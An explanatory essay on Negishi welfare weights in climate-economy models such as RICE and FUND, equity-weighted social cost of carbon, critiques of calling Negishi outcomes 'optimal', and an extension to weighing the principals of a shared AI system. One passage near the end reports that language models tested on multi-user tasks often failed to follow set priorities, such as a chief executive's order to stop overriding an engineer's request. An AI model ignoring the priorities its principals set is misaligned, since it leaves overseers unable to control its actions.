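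The planner averages the regions' preferred carbon prices, whereas a majority vote would choose one region's preferred price. With one vote per person, South would have the majority and set the price at $80, but with one vote per dollar, North would have the majority and set it at $27.

The population result also depends on η. At η = 1.5, each person in South would count for about 2.2 people in North, and the equal-weight price would be $69. The Negishi price would be $40 at any η, because it depends only on damage in dollars ("one dollar, one vote").

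### Carbon prices in RICE

The theory doesn't determine whether equal weights raise or lower the carbon price in practice, so Lang ran the 2010 version of RICE. It has 12 regions, each with its own damage and cost functions, and covers 2005 to 2595 in ten-year steps. The regions don't trade with or lend to each other. Lang optimized how much each region cuts its emissions in each period and kept saving rates at the values in the original model's baseline. η is 1.5 throughout.

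Lang used two pure discount rates, Nordhaus's 1.5 per cent a year and Stern's 0.1 per cent. Prices are in 2022 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide, and emissions are industrial emissions over the whole run.

| | Negishi weights | Equal weights, one price | Equal weights, regional prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pure discount rate 1.5%** | | | |
| Price in 2025 | $25 | $29 | $5 (Africa) to $338 (US) |
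| Peak warming | 3.00°C | 2.93°C | 2.60°C |
| Emissions relative to Negishi | – | −5% | −21% |
| **Pure discount rate 0.1%** | | | |
| Price in 2025 | about $100 | $121 | $23 (Africa) to more than $638 (EU, Japan) |
| Peak warming | 1.84°C | 1.73°C | 1.59°C |
| Emissions relative to Negishi | – | −13% | −27% |

Equal weights lead to stricter policy in every case. With a single carbon price, the weights matter much less than the discount rate. Replacing Negishi weights with equal ones raises the price by about 15 per cent at Nordhaus's rate, while replacing his rate with Stern's quadruples it. The weights have a larger effect when prices vary by region, because the extra cuts in rich and middle-income regions exceed the extra emissions in the three poorest.

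In 2025, Africa's Negishi weight is about one seventieth of the United States' weight. At η = 1.5, this ratio means that consumption per person is about 17 times as high in the United States as in Africa. Under equal weights and regional prices, the American carbon price is also about 70 times Africa's. Both ratios are about 70 because an extra dollar adds about 70 times as much utility in Africa as in the United States.

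### Why Africa makes the difference

Lang also computed the single world price that each region would prefer. For some regions, the table compares this price with the one the region would face under equal weights and prices that differ by region. Both prices are for 2025, at a pure discount rate of 1.5 per cent.

| Region | Own price under equal weights | World price it would prefer | Peak warming at its preferred prices |
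|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $338 | $30 | 2.99°C |
| Japan | $232 | $35 | 2.72°C |
| EU | $199 | $63 | 2.42°C |
| Russia | $78 | $7 | 3.98°C |
| China | $32 | $13 | 3.00°C |
| India | $10 | $29 | 2.94°C |
| Africa | $5 | $64 | 2.40°C |

Unlike the regions' own prices, their preferred world prices don't follow income. Africa and the EU prefer almost the same price, for different reasons. Africa suffers the most damage relative to the size of its economy and has the fastest-growing population. In the EU, extra cuts quickly become expensive, so a higher world price would mostly make other regions cut more. Russia suffers little damage and can make many cuts cheaply, so it would bear much of the cost of a high price and get little in return.

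The Negishi price of $25 is below what nine of the 12 regions would choose, which seems too low for an income-weighted average. The price is probably this low because regions do not all respond to a carbon price in proportion to their income. In Lang's more general formula, regions where extra emissions cuts are cheaper have more influence on the average. The three regions that prefer a price below $25 are China, Russia and Russia's Eurasian neighbours, which are also the regions where eliminating all emissions costs least per ton.

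To find the source of the gap between $25 and $29, Lang set Africa's weight to zero in the equal-weight sum and left the other 11 regions' weights equal. The carbon price then followed almost the same path as with Negishi weights, and peak warming returned to 3.00°C. In another run, Africa kept its weight, but Lang assigned it the same damage from rising temperatures, relative to the size of its economy, as the United States. Peak warming was again 3.00°C.

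The higher single price therefore depends on RICE's damage function for one region, Africa. Counting people in India and the rest of Asia equally with Americans makes almost no difference to the price, because those regions' preferred prices are already close to the Negishi price. The 15 per cent difference could shrink or disappear if RICE overstates the damage in Africa, and should be larger if RICE understates it.

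Lang's simulations use one model, without uncertainty about the climate or the economy. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of inequality between regions, because RICE's time-varying weights alter discounting too, as Anthoff and colleagues showed. And because the simulations use averages for only 12 regions, a poor household in a rich region counts as rich.

Dennig and colleagues had already modeled differences within regions in 2015 using NICE, a version of RICE that divides each region's population into five income groups. They found that the best policy is considerably stricter if damage falls mainly on the poor within each region than if it is proportional to income. Lang's results for a single price might therefore change if the world's population were divided more finely.

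### Results from other models

An earlier paper, *Optimal Global Dynamic Carbon Abatement* (Anthoff 2011), found that the choice of weights had almost no effect on total emissions. It used the 16-region FUND model with η = 1 and a pure discount rate of 1 per cent. With Negishi weights, the 2005 price was $23 per ton of carbon in every region, or about $6 per ton of carbon dioxide. With equal weights and no transfers, it ranged from less than $2 per ton of carbon in sub-Saharan Africa to $179 in the Japan and South Korea region.

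Both policies cut world emissions in 2050 by around 19 per cent, though slightly less with equal weights. Many of the cheapest cuts were in relatively poor regions such as the former Soviet Union. The equal-weight planner left some of these undone because people there would have had to pay for them.

At higher values of η, however, Anthoff found that equal weights led to less warming by 2100 than Negishi weights did. Lang's condition for regional prices helps explain this. A higher η raises the ratio of marginal utilities, which makes it more likely that the extra cuts in rich regions exceed those given up in poor ones. The two studies' results may therefore be compatible, since Lang used η = 1.5. But FUND and RICE also differ in their damage and cost estimates, so η may not fully explain the difference.

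In *Utilitarian benchmarks for emissions and pledges promote equity, climate and development* (2021), Budolfson, Anthoff and colleagues used two climate models to compare an equal-weight optimum with one that minimizes monetary costs. Peak temperature was lower with equal weights. They attribute this to emissions cuts doing less harm to people in the equal-weight optimum, which makes it worthwhile to cut more. They also compared each country's share of emissions in that optimum with its past emissions and its first pledges under the Paris Agreement.

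Bourany (2025) finds a larger effect in a newer model, where inequality raises the best uniform carbon tax by about 45 per cent. The model allows for the tax's effects on energy markets as well as for unequal incomes and damage. Bourany measures the increase against a world in which countries can make transfers, whereas Lang uses a different benchmark. When each country can have its own tax, Bourany finds that the best rates are proportional to income, so poor, hot countries should pay less than rich, cold ones.

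### The equity-weighted social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the total damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Governments use it to decide whether a regulation that reduces emissions is worth its cost. Economists usually calculate it by assuming that the world's emissions follow the path they expect, whereas an optimal carbon price assumes that the world follows the best policy.

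The usual estimate adds up dollars of damage without weights, which for a single ton is the same as using Negishi weights. An equity-weighted estimate multiplies each person's damage by an equity weight:

(c_ref / c_i)^η

Here c_i is the person's consumption and c_ref is that of a reference person, whose weight is one.

Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024), in *Equity weighting increases the social cost of carbon*, applied such weights to a US estimate and found that weighting by income multiplies the social cost of carbon by eight. The increase is so large mainly because of the choice of reference person. The median American income is higher than about 90 per cent of incomes worldwide, according to a summary of the article by the Japanese research centre JIRCAS. If a typical American has a weight of one, damage to people with lower incomes counts for more than its dollar value.

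A different reference person would give a very different figure. In the example with North and South, one more ton does $20 of damage in each region, so the unweighted total is $40. The total is $120 if the reference person is in North, because South's damage then counts five times, and $24 if the reference person is in South, because North's damage then counts a fifth. The $120 and $24 totals equal the carbon prices in North and South. Each is the most that the planner would have someone in that region pay to prevent the ton.

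Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2009), in *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change*, found that equity-weighted estimates of the social cost of carbon could differ by two orders of magnitude depending on the region used as the reference, and that the weights can change the estimate's sign. If warming brought North a gain of $30 per ton and cost South $20 per ton, the unweighted social cost would be −$10 per ton. If South's loss were given five times the weight of North's gain, the social cost would be $70 per ton in North's dollars.

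An eightfold increase in the social cost of carbon is compatible with Lang's 15 per cent increase in the optimal uniform price. The eightfold figure measures damage in the dollars of a typical American and counts only the benefits of a regulation, while Lang's planner also gives more weight to what poor people pay to cut emissions. When Lang lets the price differ by region, the American price under equal weights is more than 13 times the Negishi price.

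Income differences within countries also affect discounting. *The social cost of carbon with intragenerational inequality and economic uncertainty* points out that many people do not get richer even when average income rises, so the part of the discount rate that reflects growth doesn't apply to them.

US government guidance briefly allowed agencies to use such weights. Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), tells federal agencies how to analyse the costs and benefits of regulations. The November 2023 version let them weight by income, either in their main analysis or as a check on an unweighted one. An agency that did so had to apply the weights to all costs and benefits, so it could not weight climate damage without also weighting the effect of higher energy bills on the poor.

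According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025. On 31 January 2025, the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) required OMB to revoke it. OMB did so in February and reinstated the 2003 version.

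## Can a Negishi-weighted optimum guide policy?

A government could read RICE's optimal carbon price of $25 a ton as a description or as advice. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* quotes a 2013 passage in which Nordhaus distinguishes the positive use of optimization, which simulates a system of competitive markets, from the normative use, which compares policies by their effect on economic welfare. Negishi weights serve the positive use because they copy a market outcome. A government that wants to treat the $25 as advice also needs a reason to want that outcome.

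Stanton doubts that most readers of the results know about this gap. Stanton argues that the weights count welfare in rich regions for more, that the models apply diminishing marginal utility between generations but cancel it between regions, and that modellers call the outcome optimal without saying that they ruled out redistribution. Defenders have an answer to each objection, and there are also arguments that the Negishi optimum is good advice as it stands.

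### An algorithm for finding an equilibrium

Suppose again that each person in North has $50,000 a year and each person in South has $10,000, and that everyone has log utility. Doubling anyone's income raises their utility by the same amount, but the Negishi planner gives that gain five times as much weight in North. Stanton concludes that in such models "human welfare is more valuable in richer regions".

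Nordhaus answers that no such planner exists and that the weights only help a computer find a market outcome. He wrote that if the distribution of endowments is ethically unacceptable, the maximization is "purely algorithmic and has no compelling normative properties". An economist can use the weights to compute an equilibrium without endorsing them.

That clears the modeller of favouring the rich, but the Negishi price must then be accurate as a description, and it is not obvious what it describes, since unregulated markets put no price on emissions. Kelleher (2019), in *Reflections on the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize Awarded to William Nordhaus*, takes Nordhaus's optimum to be the policy that countries would support, given their present preferences, if they could all stop free-riding on one another. Yet in Nordhaus and Yang's results the United States gained less when everyone cooperated than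 when each country acted alone, and the single carbon prices that regions prefer in RICE range from $7 to $64. The Negishi price therefore doesn't predict what countries would agree on. At best it is one of many efficient outcomes they could agree on, and with time-varying weights, as Anthoff and colleagues showed, it isn't even efficient. Lang adds that critics doubt whether the usual modelling choices can be purely positive.

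Another reply is that the weights don't measure worth, since multiplying South's utility function by a fifth would make the weights equal without changing the outcome. It is unclear whether this reply works for RICE, which gives every region the same utility function.

Whether Stanton's objection holds depends on what the shared function means. If it means that a person with $10,000 is equally well off in either region, the modeller has put everyone on one scale, on which the weights favour North by five to one, and the objection holds. The modeller can avoid the objection only by treating the function as a description of how each region trades present consumption for future consumption. Multiplying the function by a fifth doesn't change those trades, so the function can't be used to compare well-being in North and South. But then the planner's total doesn't measure the world's well-being,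 and the modeller can report how many dollars each region gains but not that the world as a whole is better off.

This escape also commits the modeller to treating each region as a single decision-maker that lives for centuries. RICE uses one function to add up the utilities of the people who live in South now and the different people who will live there in 2100. Kelleher explains that Nordhaus infers the pure discount rate and η from observed interest rates and growth, assuming that societies already save as much as they want to. An η inferred this way describes a society's policy preferences, and it would take further argument to treat it as a measure of how much less a rich person needs a dollar than a poor one.

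### Rich generations and rich regions

Stanton accuses modellers of "trying to have it both ways" with diminishing marginal utility. If income per person grows by 1.5 per cent a year, people will be 4.4 times as rich in a century. At η = 1.5, an extra dollar for them counts as about 11 cents today, before any pure discounting. But under Negishi weights, an extra dollar for a region that is 4.4 times as rich as its neighbour counts as much as one for the neighbour.

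As a view about welfare, this is inconsistent. If being richer makes a dollar matter less, it should do so whether the richer person lives later or elsewhere. The modellers chose the weights because they wanted realistic transfers or wanted to keep climate policy separate from development. Those are reasons to leave something out of a study, but they don't affect how much a dollar is worth to the people who receive it.

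As a simulation of a market, however, the treatment is consistent. With one weight per region and free lending, the planner's condition for region i in period t is

α_i × u′(c_i(t)) / (1 + ρ)^t = p(t)

where p(t) is today's price of a dollar delivered in period t. This price is the same for every region. A dollar in 2100 counts for less than a dollar now because anyone can secure it for less by lending today. A dollar in North counts for as much as a dollar in South because it buys the same goods. In both cases the planner values the dollar at its market price.

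This defence relies on modelling each region as an agent that lives for ever. Stanton points out that observing how someone discounts her own later years is quite different from using that rate to weigh harm to other generations. People born in 2100 take no part in today's lending, so interest rates reflect only what living people will give up for their own future and their descendants'. Even if a model reproduces those rates perfectly, that doesn't show that living people give up enough.

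The inconsistency of counting diminishing marginal utility between generations but not between regions can also push climate policy in either direction. Counting it between generations weakens the case for early emissions cuts, because the people who benefit will be richer. Cancelling it between regions can raise or lower the carbon price.

### What "optimal" leaves out

The objection to the word "optimal" is the easiest to defend. Stanton thinks it extremely likely that many users of the results, perhaps most, don't know that the recommended policy is optimal only if rich countries' welfare has priority and nobody redistributes income. Stanton offers no survey to support this, but the technical papers make it plausible. Many of them say that the weights equalize the shadow price of capital across regions. In a standard model with the same technology everywhere, this is equivalent to equalizing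 the weighted marginal utility of consumption, since both depend on capital per worker, but few outsiders would guess that. Lang repeats the complaint, citing both Stanton and a 2014 paper by Abbott and Fenichel subtitled *Negishi welfare weights without apology*, so evidently even people who aren't hostile to the weights can find the explanations poor.

Some modellers were open about what they had done. Nordhaus and Yang wrote that they were not defending the existing distribution, and Manne spoke plainly of dollar voting rights. But a minister who reads a summary will probably not have read either statement.

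Kelleher objects to the word "optimal", which Nordhaus applies to the path that maximises the models' objective, even though he insists that the models are positive. Nordhaus also calls the matching policies "economically desirable". Kelleher opens with Kenneth Arrow's 1963 remark that anyone who gives a technical definition to a word with such favourable connotations is implicitly recommending the thing defined. The Nobel committee seems to have understood "optimal" as a recommendation, since it praised models that can "rank different policies according to their desirability".

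An author can also leave out the conditions on his own result. In a 2013 book, Nordhaus called 2.8°C of warming optimal. A slide in his 2018 Nobel lecture gave 4°C, which the book had called optimal only on the assumption that few countries take part. The difference has nothing to do with Negishi weights, but a reader of the slide could not have known the assumption behind the figure.

Stanton proposes four remedies, which modellers could also combine:

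1. Keep the weights, but explain what they do to the results.
2. Drop the weights and let the model redistribute income, ideally publishing the results with and without weights side by side.
3. Maximize the sum of regional incomes instead of utilities, with an optional weight for poorer regions that policymakers can turn up or down.
4. Use models that don't maximize welfare.

Disclosure costs almost nothing and fully answers the complaint about wording. It leaves the other two where they were.

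As Stanton describes it, dropping the weights would lead the model to equalize incomes and find the best climate policy for a world of equal incomes. That policy would be of limited use to a government in an unequal world. But Stanton treats removing the weights and permitting transfers as a single step, and a modeller can remove the weights without permitting transfers.

Maximizing money treats rich regions and rich generations alike, so it removes the inconsistency. Its effect on climate policy depends on the discount rate. With a pure rate of time preference of 1.5 per cent, growth of 2 per cent and η = 1.5, the usual discount rate is 4.5 per cent, and $100 of damage a century from now counts as $1.23 today. Maximizing money ignores diminishing marginal utility, which leaves only the pure rate, and the same damage counts as about $23. But if a planner with that objective controlled saving,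 it would keep investing and put off consumption as long as capital earned more than 1.5 per cent. A modeller could avoid this problem by fixing the saving rates or discounting at the market rate of interest, but using the market rate would again give future damage a low value.

Stanton's example of the fourth remedy is PAGE, the model used in the Stern review. PAGE assumes log utility but doesn't tend to equalize incomes, because it simulates the policies a user supplies and doesn't search for the best one. The user still has to choose between those policies, and choosing by adding up utilities requires welfare weights.

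### Efficiency first, distribution afterwards

A more ambitious defence is that climate policy should aim only for efficiency. It relies on the second welfare theorem, with the carbon price removing the waste and lump-sum transfers dealing with inequality. Ng's case for treating a dollar as a dollar within one country has the same structure.

Nordhaus came close to this position in 2012, when commenting on lectures by the philosopher John Broome. He said that if he could go back twenty years, he would write his work differently, separating climate policy, which moves the world to the Pareto frontier, from distributional policy, which chooses a place on the frontier. Kelleher agrees that these are separate questions but concludes, awkwardly for Nordhaus, that someone who considers only climate policy cannot call one route to the frontier more optimal than another, because that comparison is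 about distribution.

Kelleher still finds a use for market-based figures. Suppose a measure taken now would prevent $1,000 of damage in 100 years, and capital earns 6 per cent. Future people would pay up to $1,000 to avoid the damage, but about $3 invested today would grow to that amount. The measure can therefore leave both generations better off only if it costs less than about $3. Identifying the emissions cuts that could benefit everyone requires market interest rates, whatever their ethical merits. In *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, Kelleher (2024) examines four reasons economists give for tying discount rates to market rates, and concludes that philosophers have correctly criticized three of them but are mistaken in their criticism of the fourth.

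Efficiency is hard to separate from distribution because the efficient amount of emissions cuts depends on who holds the wealth. Lang takes this point from Shiell's *Equity and efficiency in international markets for pollution permits* (2003). People will generally pay more to avoid harm when they are richer, so a transfer of wealth changes the total everyone would pay.

In the earlier example, North's 3 billion people earn $150 trillion and South's 5 billion earn $50 trillion, so the same $20 of damage per ton is three times as large a share of South's income as of North's. The table assumes that the amount people would pay to avoid the damage rises in proportion to their income, and that the cost of cutting emissions stays the same.

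| Share of its income that North gives to South | North's damage per ton | South's damage per ton | Efficient carbon price | Total cut (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 | $20 | $40 | 1.6 billion |
| 10% | $18 | $26 | $44 | 1.76 billion |
| 25% | $15 | $35 | $50 | 2.0 billion |
| 50% | $10 | $50 | $60 | 2.4 billion |

At 50 per cent, everybody has $25,000. A government that set the price at $40 and made these transfers afterwards would cut emissions by a third less than it should. The Negishi price is efficient only if the transfers don't take place.

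How much this matters depends on the kind of damage. A ruined harvest worth $20 is a $20 loss however income is distributed, so the table overstates the effect for lost output. The table fits illness, early death and the loss of places people care about better. If damage were the same share of income in both regions, moving income between them would leave the total unchanged.

Sen argues in *The Moral Standing of the Market* (1985) that the second welfare theorem has very little practical relevance if a country has no political mechanism for redistributing ownership, or is reluctant to use one. Stanton quotes Sen making a similar point about the compensation test, which is unnecessary if the winners do compensate the losers, because one can judge the actual outcome, while if they don't, it is unclear in what sense society has improved.

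Together, Shiell's and Sen's points seriously weaken the defence that people can ignore distribution now because transfers will settle it later. If the transfers are made, $40 was probably the wrong price. Without them, $40 is efficient, but so are many other prices, and the justification for ignoring distribution no longer holds.

### When large transfers will not happen

Modellers more often defend the weights by saying that large transfers are politically impossible. In the example, equal incomes would require North to give up $75 trillion a year. Stanton replies that countries already redistribute through grants, loans, technical assistance and debt relief, but that shows only that some transfers are possible. Stanton's better reply is that climate modellers regularly recommend emissions cuts that today's technology can't deliver, so excluding a policy because it seems impractical is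 arbitrary.

Even if the defenders are right about the politics, it doesn't follow that South's welfare should count for less. To keep the two matters apart, Lang proposes that the modeller first choose a social welfare function on ethical grounds and then list what the planner cannot do. A ban on transfers then limits the outcomes the planner can reach without changing the weights. Equitable Growth takes the same view in a note on Stanton's article, arguing that even if global redistribution cannot and will not happen, good policies are those that do the most good when everyone's utility counts equally.

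The difference shows up even in choices that involve no transfer. Imagine an international fund that can afford only one sea wall. A wall in North would prevent $30 billion of damage, and an equally feasible wall in South would prevent $20 billion. The Negishi planner builds in North because it counts dollars equally. A planner with equal weights builds in South, where each dollar adds five times as much utility. Political limits on taxing North give no reason to choose either wall, yet the Negishi weights still favor North.

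A defender could say that the southern wall is really redistribution and that North would object to it. If so, the modeller can add that objection to the constraints too. Suppose North will accept any carbon policy that leaves it no worse off than it would be without one. The next table applies this limit to the example in which an extra dollar on the carbon price cuts emissions by 30 million tons in North and 10 million in South.

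| Planner | Price in North | Price in South | North's net gain | South's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | $40 | $40 | $8 billion | $24 billion |
| Equal weights, one price, North must not lose | $53 | $53 | $0 | $28 billion |
| Equal weights, regional prices, North must not lose | $49 | $34 | $0 | $31 billion |

Even when North has a veto, the equal-weight planner doesn't arrive at the Negishi price. North's negotiators might also demand a share of the gains, which would bring the results closer together, but that would be a further assumption about bargaining that the modeller should state.

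Lang admits that realistic constraints are hard to specify and suggests trying a range of them. A modeller could hide a value judgement in a constraint, but a reader who sees "North must not lose" can dispute it, or ask what would happen if North accepted a loss of $10 billion. A reader who sees a weight of five to one can't tell what limit it stands for. Lang also notes that governments have agreed in principle to take some account of inequality, since the 1992 UN climate convention refers to "common but differentiated responsibilities".

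Trade in emissions permits also weakens the premise. Shiell argues that if countries can trade permits at modest cost, there is probably no good reason to make some countries cut at a higher marginal cost than others. A policy with one permit price will almost certainly do better, because the initial allocation of permits can redistribute income. At $40 a ton, allocating permits for a billion tons to South instead of North transfers $40 billion. Nordhaus and Yang already assume a permit market of this kind, so a planner who could choose the allocation could make transfers. North might refuse such an allocation, but the modeller could no longer say that there was no way to make the transfers.

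In practice, an ethical approach and one that simulates the market may recommend similar emissions cuts. Shiell's *Descriptive, Prescriptive and Second-Best Approaches* sets the pure discount rate and the regional weights by the principle of anonymity, under which it shouldn't matter who a person is. The recommended cuts can be larger or smaller than those from a common descriptive model, depending on how strongly the planner dislikes inequality, which the principle leaves open. A government would have to do the ethical calculation to know whether the two approaches lead to similar cuts.

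### Keeping what one owns

One can also defend the market outcome without appealing to welfare. On this view, people may keep what they own and exchange it with anyone who is willing. A competitive equilibrium respects these rights, and since nobody has to trade, each person ends up at least as well off as she would be with only her endowment. An equal-weight planner with unlimited power to make transfers, by contrast, would take half of North's income. The Negishi weights would be a by-product of respecting property, and the fact that they are larger for the rich would be irrelevant.

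Sen opens *The Moral Standing of the Market* by granting that most of us would perish without markets, because we don't produce the things we need to survive. This is a strong argument for letting people trade, but it applies equally to any set of endowments. If North and South swapped everything they own, the same argument would support the opposite outcome. A defender therefore needs a separate argument that people in North are entitled to what they have. Someone who thinks their wealth came mainly from work and saving will find the defence more convincing than someone who attributes it to conquest, inheritance or being born in the right place. Stanton quotes Paul Samuelson's summary of the view, held by earlier economists such as Marshall and Edgeworth, that dollars spent in the market would deserve equal ethical weight only after a redistribution of the initial wealth.

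Even secure ownership of land, factories and savings would not settle climate policy because, as Stanton observes, climate negotiators still dispute how to divide the atmosphere.

Respect for property may count against the Negishi optimum. Someone who damages a neighbour's property normally owes compensation, and the usual Negishi solution includes none. Suppose that after the cuts North still emits 10 billion tons a year and South 5 billion, and that each ton does $20 of damage in the other region. North would owe South $200 billion and South would owe North $100 billion, so North would owe a net $100 billion, about four times what South gains from the Negishi carbon price. Anyone defending an outcome in which North pays nothing would have to show that emitters own the right to emit, and owning factories doesn't establish that.

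## An AI that weighs its principals by what they own

Unlike the imaginary planner in RICE, an AI that serves several people actually has to weigh their interests against one another. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the examples of a couple who share a household robot and two nations that jointly deploy a powerful AI system. The principals, the people or organizations whose interests the AI should serve, will sometimes want different things. If they can't agree on how the AI should settle these conflicts, they may each get their own, which for nations could mean an arms race.

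### Efficient policies and their weights

The basic theorem comes from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose that a group and each of its members rank gambles by expected utility, and that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

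Critch applies this to policies, which are complete plans for what a machine does after anything it might observe. If the principals share the same beliefs about the world, every Pareto efficient policy maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities, with weights that stay the same over time. (If their beliefs differ, the weights must shift towards whoever better predicts what the machine observes, as Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, also show.)

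The proof resembles the earlier argument about Ana's and Ben's frontier but doesn't require diminishing marginal utility. The machine can choose once, at random, between two policies and then follow the one it chose. The expected utilities from doing this lie on the straight line between those of the two policies, so the frontier never curves inward.

The theorem, like efficiency in general, doesn't determine the weights. Critch leaves them to bargaining, in which each side would compare an offer with what it could get without an agreement.

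Sometimes the weights don't determine what the robot does. In one of Critch's examples, a robot can give a cake to Alice, give it to Bob or cut it in half. Each of them gets a utility of 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. If they have the same beliefs, any weight for Alice between one third and two thirds leads the robot to halve the cake. At exactly two thirds, halving it and giving her all of it are equally good. So no weights can express an agreement to give Alice the whole cake exactly half the time and halve it otherwise. Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly so that the frontier becomes curved, which removes such ties.

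The utilities in these results describe how people rank gambles, and those rankings do not necessarily show how well off people are. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen criticized Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics. An AI designer can take the form of the objective from the theorem, but it gives no reason to count Alice for more or less than Bob.

### How designers set the weights

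Recent work on AI systems with several users mostly takes the weights from outside the model. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define the agent's objective as a weighted sum of users' utilities, with each weight "externally specified". They tested 26 language models on tasks with priorities fixed in advance. In one task, users with more authority take precedence, so a chief executive's order to stop developing a model overrides an engineer's request to continue. In another, the agent schedules a meeting and everyone counts equally. The models often failed to follow the priorities when instructions conflicted, so specifying weights does not guarantee that an AI will follow them. Yang and colleagues leave more general ways of weighing users to future work.

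*Harness-MU* (2026) also ranks users by their place in an organization. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, weigh people by need and by the purpose of the application. They study how to spend a limited budget for human feedback when an AI model predicts the remaining preferences. A designer can give extra weight to a target group, such as students who prefer guiding questions to short answers. The method also favours people whose preferences the training data represents poorly. Its formula is the isoelastic function again, applied to accuracy instead of consumption, and one setting they test corresponds to η = 6.

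They also prove that if a budget is large enough to meet a minimum standard for every group, some set of weights produces an allocation that does so. Negishi's procedure is similar, but uses each person's budget in place of the minimum standard.

An unweighted sum is also a choice of weights. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) argues that even uniform weights imply a view about how to distribute value. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) uses a plain sum for an AI with several principals, but notes that scaling each principal's rewards can reproduce any other weights. A designer who rescales everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1 has therefore chosen weights, perhaps without realizing it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that conflicts between principals are partly a matter of governance, because somebody must decide whose interests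 take precedence.

Negishi's theorem suggests weighing principals by what they own. The application below is extrapolated from the economics rather than taken from any of these papers, and its examples are invented.

### What a Negishi rule would need

The designer would first need a list of principals. An AI that deals with the shared system on a company's behalf shouldn't count as an extra principal, because the company could then gain influence by using more such AIs. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) handles this in a market model by charging whatever an AI delegate uses to the person or organization it acts for. Employees, customers and neighbours would count only if the designer put them on the list or a principal cared about them.

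Each principal also needs an endowment. Money and computing power are fairly easy to record, but legal rights are harder. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay written in a personal capacity, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind's policy staff imagines a world in which everyone has an AI agent that negotiates with other people's agents over things like noise and traffic. Before the agents can bargain, somebody must decide whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet, which Krier calls "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". Similarly, if a principal of a shared AI may veto a decision, that veto is part of its endowment, and the others might have to buy it.

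The AI would then have to estimate each principal's utility function. Critch expects it to learn these functions from people because they can rarely specify them explicitly. Finally, it would adjust the weights until each principal's share cost exactly as much as its endowment was worth.

### Dividing an AI's time

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, pool their computers to run an AI for 100 hours a week. Alder's computers provide 70 of these hours, Birch's 25 and Cedar's 5. With only one good, the companies have nothing to trade, so the market leaves each with the hours it contributed. If each has log utility in hours, the Negishi weights are 70, 25 and 5 per cent.

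With η = 2, the weights are proportional to the squares of the hours, so they are about 88, 11 and 0.5 per cent. The allocation doesn't change, just as it didn't with Ana's and Ben's grain. Cedar still gets its 5 hours, although its weight is about a tenth of what it was.

| Weights for Alder, Birch and Cedar | η | Hours each receives |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 25 and 5% (Negishi) | 1 | 70, 25 and 5 |
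| 88, 11 and 0.5% (Negishi) | 2 | 70, 25 and 5 |
| 70, 25 and 5% | 2 | 54, 32 and 14 |
| Equal | 1 or 2 | 33⅓ each |

In the third row, a designer sets the weights equal to the companies' contributions without checking the utility function. Cedar gets almost three times the hours it contributed, and Alder gets fewer than it contributed.

The rule becomes more useful when the companies want different things. Suppose half of each company's hours fall in the day and half at night. Alder values day and night hours equally, Birch would spend four fifths of any budget on day hours, and Cedar would spend four fifths on night hours. With logarithmic utilities, the Negishi weights are still 70, 25 and 5 per cent.

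| Company | Day and night hours from its own computers | Day and night hours under Negishi weights | Gain, as an equal percentage increase in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 35 and 35 | 31.3 and 39.8 | 0.7% |
| Birch | 12.5 and 12.5 | 17.9 and 5.7 | 14% |
| Cedar | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.9 and 4.5 | 31% |

All three companies gain, and the smallest gains most in percentage terms, because the prices of day and night hours depend mainly on what Alder wants. In the ideal exchange model, no company ends up worse off than if it had kept its endowment. This answers one of Critch's concerns, that an efficient policy might give a principal less than it could get without an agreement. Equal weights would give Alder about 17 day hours and 17 night hours, less than half of what its own computers provide. Alder would probably leave, and the others could no longer trade with it.

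The guarantee covers only what the companies would do with their own computers if the others left them alone. If Birch and Cedar could use a shared AI to take Alder's customers, Alder might be worse off outside the pool than it was before the pool existed, and so might accept fewer hours than it contributes. The nations in Critch's example are in this position, because how well each would do without cooperating depends on what the other builds.

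The companies could also trade the hours themselves instead of using an AI to imitate a market. The best reason not to is that negotiating takes time and effort, but AI may make negotiating easier. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is sharply reducing the costs of finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements. If that is right, three AI agents, each serving one company, could reach a similar division without anyone estimating and weighing utilities.

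### Exaggerating what one wants

A Negishi rule removes one incentive to exaggerate. If Cedar multiplied its reported log utility by ten, an AI with equal weights would raise Cedar's time from 33 hours to 83. Under the Negishi rule, Cedar would still get 5 hours, because the weights cancel out the scale of each utility function.

This protection works only if the AI calculates the weights from the same reports it uses to make decisions. If the designer had fixed the weights at 70, 25 and 5 per cent beforehand, Cedar's exaggeration would raise its time to about 34 hours.

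A trader can still gain by lying about its utility function. Polak (2016), in *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies*, studies how large this gain can be when everyone else tells the truth. In a market where people have fixed amounts of money and spend fixed shares of it on each good, a lie can raise the trader's utility by at most about 44 per cent. When people own goods instead of money, the lie can also change the value of the trader's own goods, and the gain has no upper limit.

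In Polak's extreme case, one trader owns all of the first good and the other owns all of the second. The second trader spends nearly everything on the good she already owns. The first wants both goods equally but claims to want only his own. Hardly anybody then seems to want to buy the second good, so its price drops to zero and the first trader ends up with everything. If everyone owns some of each of two goods, the gain is again limited to 44 per cent. Polak gives an example with three goods in which the gain is about 50 per cent.

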